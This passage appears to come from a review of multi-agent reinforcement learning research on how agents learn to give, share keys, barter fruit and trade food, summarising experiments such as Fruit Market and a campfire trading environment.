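| Agents see their own last action | Plain policy-gradient agents do much better than random play; the others do not improve |
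| Agents see their last two or four actions | Worse than with one |
| Agents see their last eight or sixteen actions | About as good as with one |
| Agents see their last eight actions in shuffled order | Success falls almost to zero |
| Extra reward for dropping the key after opening the door | Agents learn to share sooner |
| Penalty for holding the key after opening the door | Agents tend to avoid the key altogether |
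| A random agent moves first in each episode | Success almost disappears |

The information that helped was about the agent's own action, so the agent could remember, until the collective reward arrived, that it had dropped the key. None of these tests let an agent see its partner drop the key, so they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the gift being hidden.

### A correction for a partner that is still learning

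Even the policy-gradient agents that saw their last action were unreliable, with success rates that rose and fell sharply. Malenfant and Richards attribute this to the collective reward, which depends on the partner's policy and so changes whenever the partner learns. They add a correction term to agent i's update:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J=\mathbb{E}\left[Q_i\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)+\Psi_i\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\nabla_{\theta_j}J_c\right]$$

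Here $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are the parameters of the two agents' policies, $Q_i$ is agent i's estimated return, and $J_c$ is the expected collective reward. The first part is the ordinary policy gradient. The second part measures how a change in agent i's policy would alter the effect of agent j's policy on the collective reward. The scaling factor $\Psi_i$ shrinks in size as the agent's final action becomes more random.

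The simplified formula, 2rdu, shows why such a term could help. What agent j learns about using the key can produce the collective reward only if agent i sometimes leaves it. The ordinary gradient with respect to d is 2ru, which is zero if u is zero, but the mixed derivative with respect to d and u is 2r, however small they are.

Calculating the correction term requires the partner's policy. Since the best policy is the same for both agents, Malenfant and Richards also tried self-correction, in which each agent uses its own policy instead. They trained the agents for 26,000 episodes, with the last action as an input throughout. All versions reached fairly high success, including agents with no correction, so agents could learn to share without the term. Correction with the partner's policy reduced the variance in success somewhat, and self-correction reduced it most. Two versions of LOLA,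 the opponent-shaping method, reached similar median success but fluctuated more.

When the researchers reversed the sign of the self-correction term, agents competed for the key and shared it less. This suggests that the term affects giving as well as the noise in learning. The mathematical case for the term is weaker, because one step of the derivation moves a derivative from the policy to the reward, which is not valid in general. The term is better seen as a rule of thumb that worked in this task. The term also requires agents to know which part of their reward is individual and which is collective.

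### Apples for bananas

In a swap, each agent gets something back at once, which should make giving easier to learn. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a game called Fruit Market. Ten agents spend 1,000 steps on a map of apple and banana trees. Five are Apple Farmers, which harvest ripe apples immediately but have a 5% chance per step of harvesting ripe bananas. They earn a reward of 1 for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. The other five are Banana Farmers, whose harvesting abilities and rewards are the reverse.

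Each harvest yields two fruits. An Apple Farmer has to wait at a tree for 20 steps on average to harvest two bananas, and gets a reward of 16 for eating both. If it finds a partner, it can instead pick two apples in a single step and swap them for two bananas.

To trade, an agent chooses one of 18 offers, such as three apples for two bananas. When two agents within four squares of each other make compatible offers, the program swaps the fruit for them. Agents soon learned to specialize in the fruit they could harvest easily and to eat the one they preferred. Prices also depended on supply. Agents settled on three apples for three bananas when there were equal numbers of apple and banana trees, and on three apples for two bananas when apple trees were twice as common. On maps where prices differed between regions, some agents became merchants and carried fruit from where it was cheap to where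 it was expensive.

However, trade depended on a penalty for hunger. An agent that hadn't eaten for 30 steps lost 1 reward per step until it ate. Trained agents almost never incurred this penalty, yet without it they hardly traded. They ate fruit as soon as they picked it, and mostly picked the kind they liked best, so they had no spare fruit to offer and couldn't learn what they could get for it. The penalty gave them a reason to carry a reserve. Trade also appeared without the penalty when each agent could harvest only its own type of fruit, though it took longer.

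One test replaced the offers with two simpler actions, dropping fruit on the ground and handing it to the nearest agent. Each apple passed from an Apple Farmer to a Banana Farmer could have raised the group's total reward by 7, but after brief exploration, agents stopped using these actions. The giver lost its fruit immediately and had no guarantee of getting any back.

The built-in swap removed this risk. Johanson and colleagues also made the program favor the more generous offers, which encouraged agents to try new prices. When they required offers to match exactly instead, agents traded little or not at all in 4 of 14 runs. The learning algorithm also mattered. Agents that used an older algorithm, A2C, never learned to trade, and half of them never learned to feed themselves.

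The trading rules also affected who gained. When agents could accept the best offer nearby, they traded more and earned more in total. But in all 14 runs, one type of farmer ended up making all the offers while the other only accepted them, and prices shifted to favor the type making the offers. Johanson and colleagues suggest that accepting is easier to learn, so the agents that learn it first can be exploited by those still adjusting their offers.

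### Trading around a campfire

In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023), agents learned to trade using only the actions of moving, picking up food and putting it down. Four agents gather fruit on one side of a map and greens on the other. At each step, an agent automatically eats 0.1 units of each food it carries. It earns a reward of 0.1 if it eats one kind and 1 if it eats both. All agents have the same tastes and abilities, so they have a reason to trade only when they have gathered different foods.

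Days and nights last 24 steps each. An agent in the dark loses up to 10 per step, but a campfire in the middle of the map keeps a three-by-three area safe. A day is long enough to empty one food patch, but an agent that wants both kinds of food has to stay out for part of the night.

For about 45,000 training iterations, the agents gathered food by day and sat by the fire at night without trading. Then they began to exchange food, at first in tiny amounts. In four of five runs, they settled into pairs with a fixed routine. Each agent dropped half a unit of food, and the two changed places and picked up what the other had left. Together, the four agents came to exchange about nine units of each food over three nights, which is close to the practical maximum.

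The routine protects both partners. They stand at least a square apart, so each has time to take its food back if the other doesn't put anything down. To test this, Garbus and Pollack took control of one agent at a time and tried to cheat its partner, but they failed with every pair. They estimate that an agent loses only 0.5 when it is cheated once and gains about 4.5 from a completed swap, so this caution probably survived because it gave partners a reason to hand over food in return.

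The agents were less careful with outsiders. An agent controlled by the researchers stole food from seven of the eight pairs. Agents also varied widely in whether they would trade with anyone other than their usual partner, so most had learned a routine with one agent rather than a general rule of exchange.

### Giving food away to be left alone

In the fifth run, one agent gathered both foods for itself and had little reason to trade. Two others, Blue and Orange, shared a patch of fruit, and Pink had a whole patch of greens. Pink learned to drop some greens near Orange and trade with Blue while Orange went to collect them.

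When the researchers stopped Pink from leaving this food, Orange got in the way of the trade and tried to take what the others put down. Garbus and Pollack compare the behavior to tolerated theft, a term from research on food sharing in animals and early humans. It means letting others take food that isn't worth defending.

Pink made a one-way gift of greens it could have used itself, yet this behavior persisted through training. Unlike most givers of reward, Pink benefited within a few steps, because it could then trade undisturbed. The pattern appeared every time the researchers tested the final agents from this run. It also appeared in 3 of 10 further runs in which one food was more plentiful than the other.

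Those runs also produced free gifts of a different kind. Agents with the more plentiful food had more than they could eat, so they lost nothing by dropping some of it, and at first they often got nothing back. The others then began to offer the scarcer food in return. Swaps settled at close to one for one even though patches held six units of one food and four of the other, which Garbus and Pollack do not explain.

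### What made exchange possible

Agents stopped dropping fruit in Fruit Market but learned to swap dropped food around the campfire. Garbus and Pollack attribute the swapping to the long nights, when the same agents sit close together with nothing else to do. They compare this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent can respond to what its partner just did.

Their tests fit this explanation but don't establish it. When they lowered the maximum penalty for darkness from 10 to 3, agents traded less and earned less. With no penalty, some agents dropped food they didn't need, but others rarely gave anything in return. However, besides reducing the agents' time together, a lower penalty makes it easier for each agent to collect both foods itself, so they also had less need to trade.

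How fast agents can eat may matter just as much. In Fruit Market, an agent can eat its fruit immediately for reward, which leaves it with nothing to exchange. In the campfire environment, an agent can eat at most 0.1 units per step, so it reaches the fire with plenty left and has many chances to learn what happens when it drops some. Adding this limit to Fruit Market would show whether agents there could also trade by dropping fruit.

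### Observation, need and unequal value

Observation helped most when it let agents connect a transfer to what followed. In the campfire task, each agent could see what its partner was carrying and whether it had put anything down, and the return came within a few steps. In the Manitokan task, the giver's only return was a later reward that also depended on its partner's skill. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) introduces a cooperative game in which agents also make their needs visible, by broadcasting requests for materials, food or water. Any agent that has the requested item can supply it from any distance. The agents have specialized roles, such as a Miner that gathers ores and stone and a Forager that gathers food and water.

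Need gives agents a reason to exchange goods, but they still have to discover how. In the Manitokan task, the second agent can't open its door unless the first gives up the key, yet the first did not learn to share. Hunger helped in Fruit Market because it made agents carry something they could trade.

A difference in value was also not enough for agents to learn to hand over goods. Once an agent had used the key, it was worth nothing to that agent and a great deal to its partner, but most algorithms never learned to pass it on. In Fruit Market, fruit was worth eight times as much to the other type of farmer, yet agents stopped giving it away unless the program guaranteed something in return.

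In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), language models trade with the same kind of difference in value, as each agent prefers the resource that the other has in abundance. The agents take turns sending messages, which they can use to ask about preferences and propose trades. If they don't agree before the message limit, both keep what they had. The game tests how well the agents negotiate, because they start with the concept of a trade, whereas the agents in Fruit Market and around the campfire had to discover exchange by trial and error.

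No test of the Manitokan task gave agents a reason to keep the key. If the key could also open a second door for its holder, an agent would lose something by giving it away, and the task would test selfishness as well as credit assignment.
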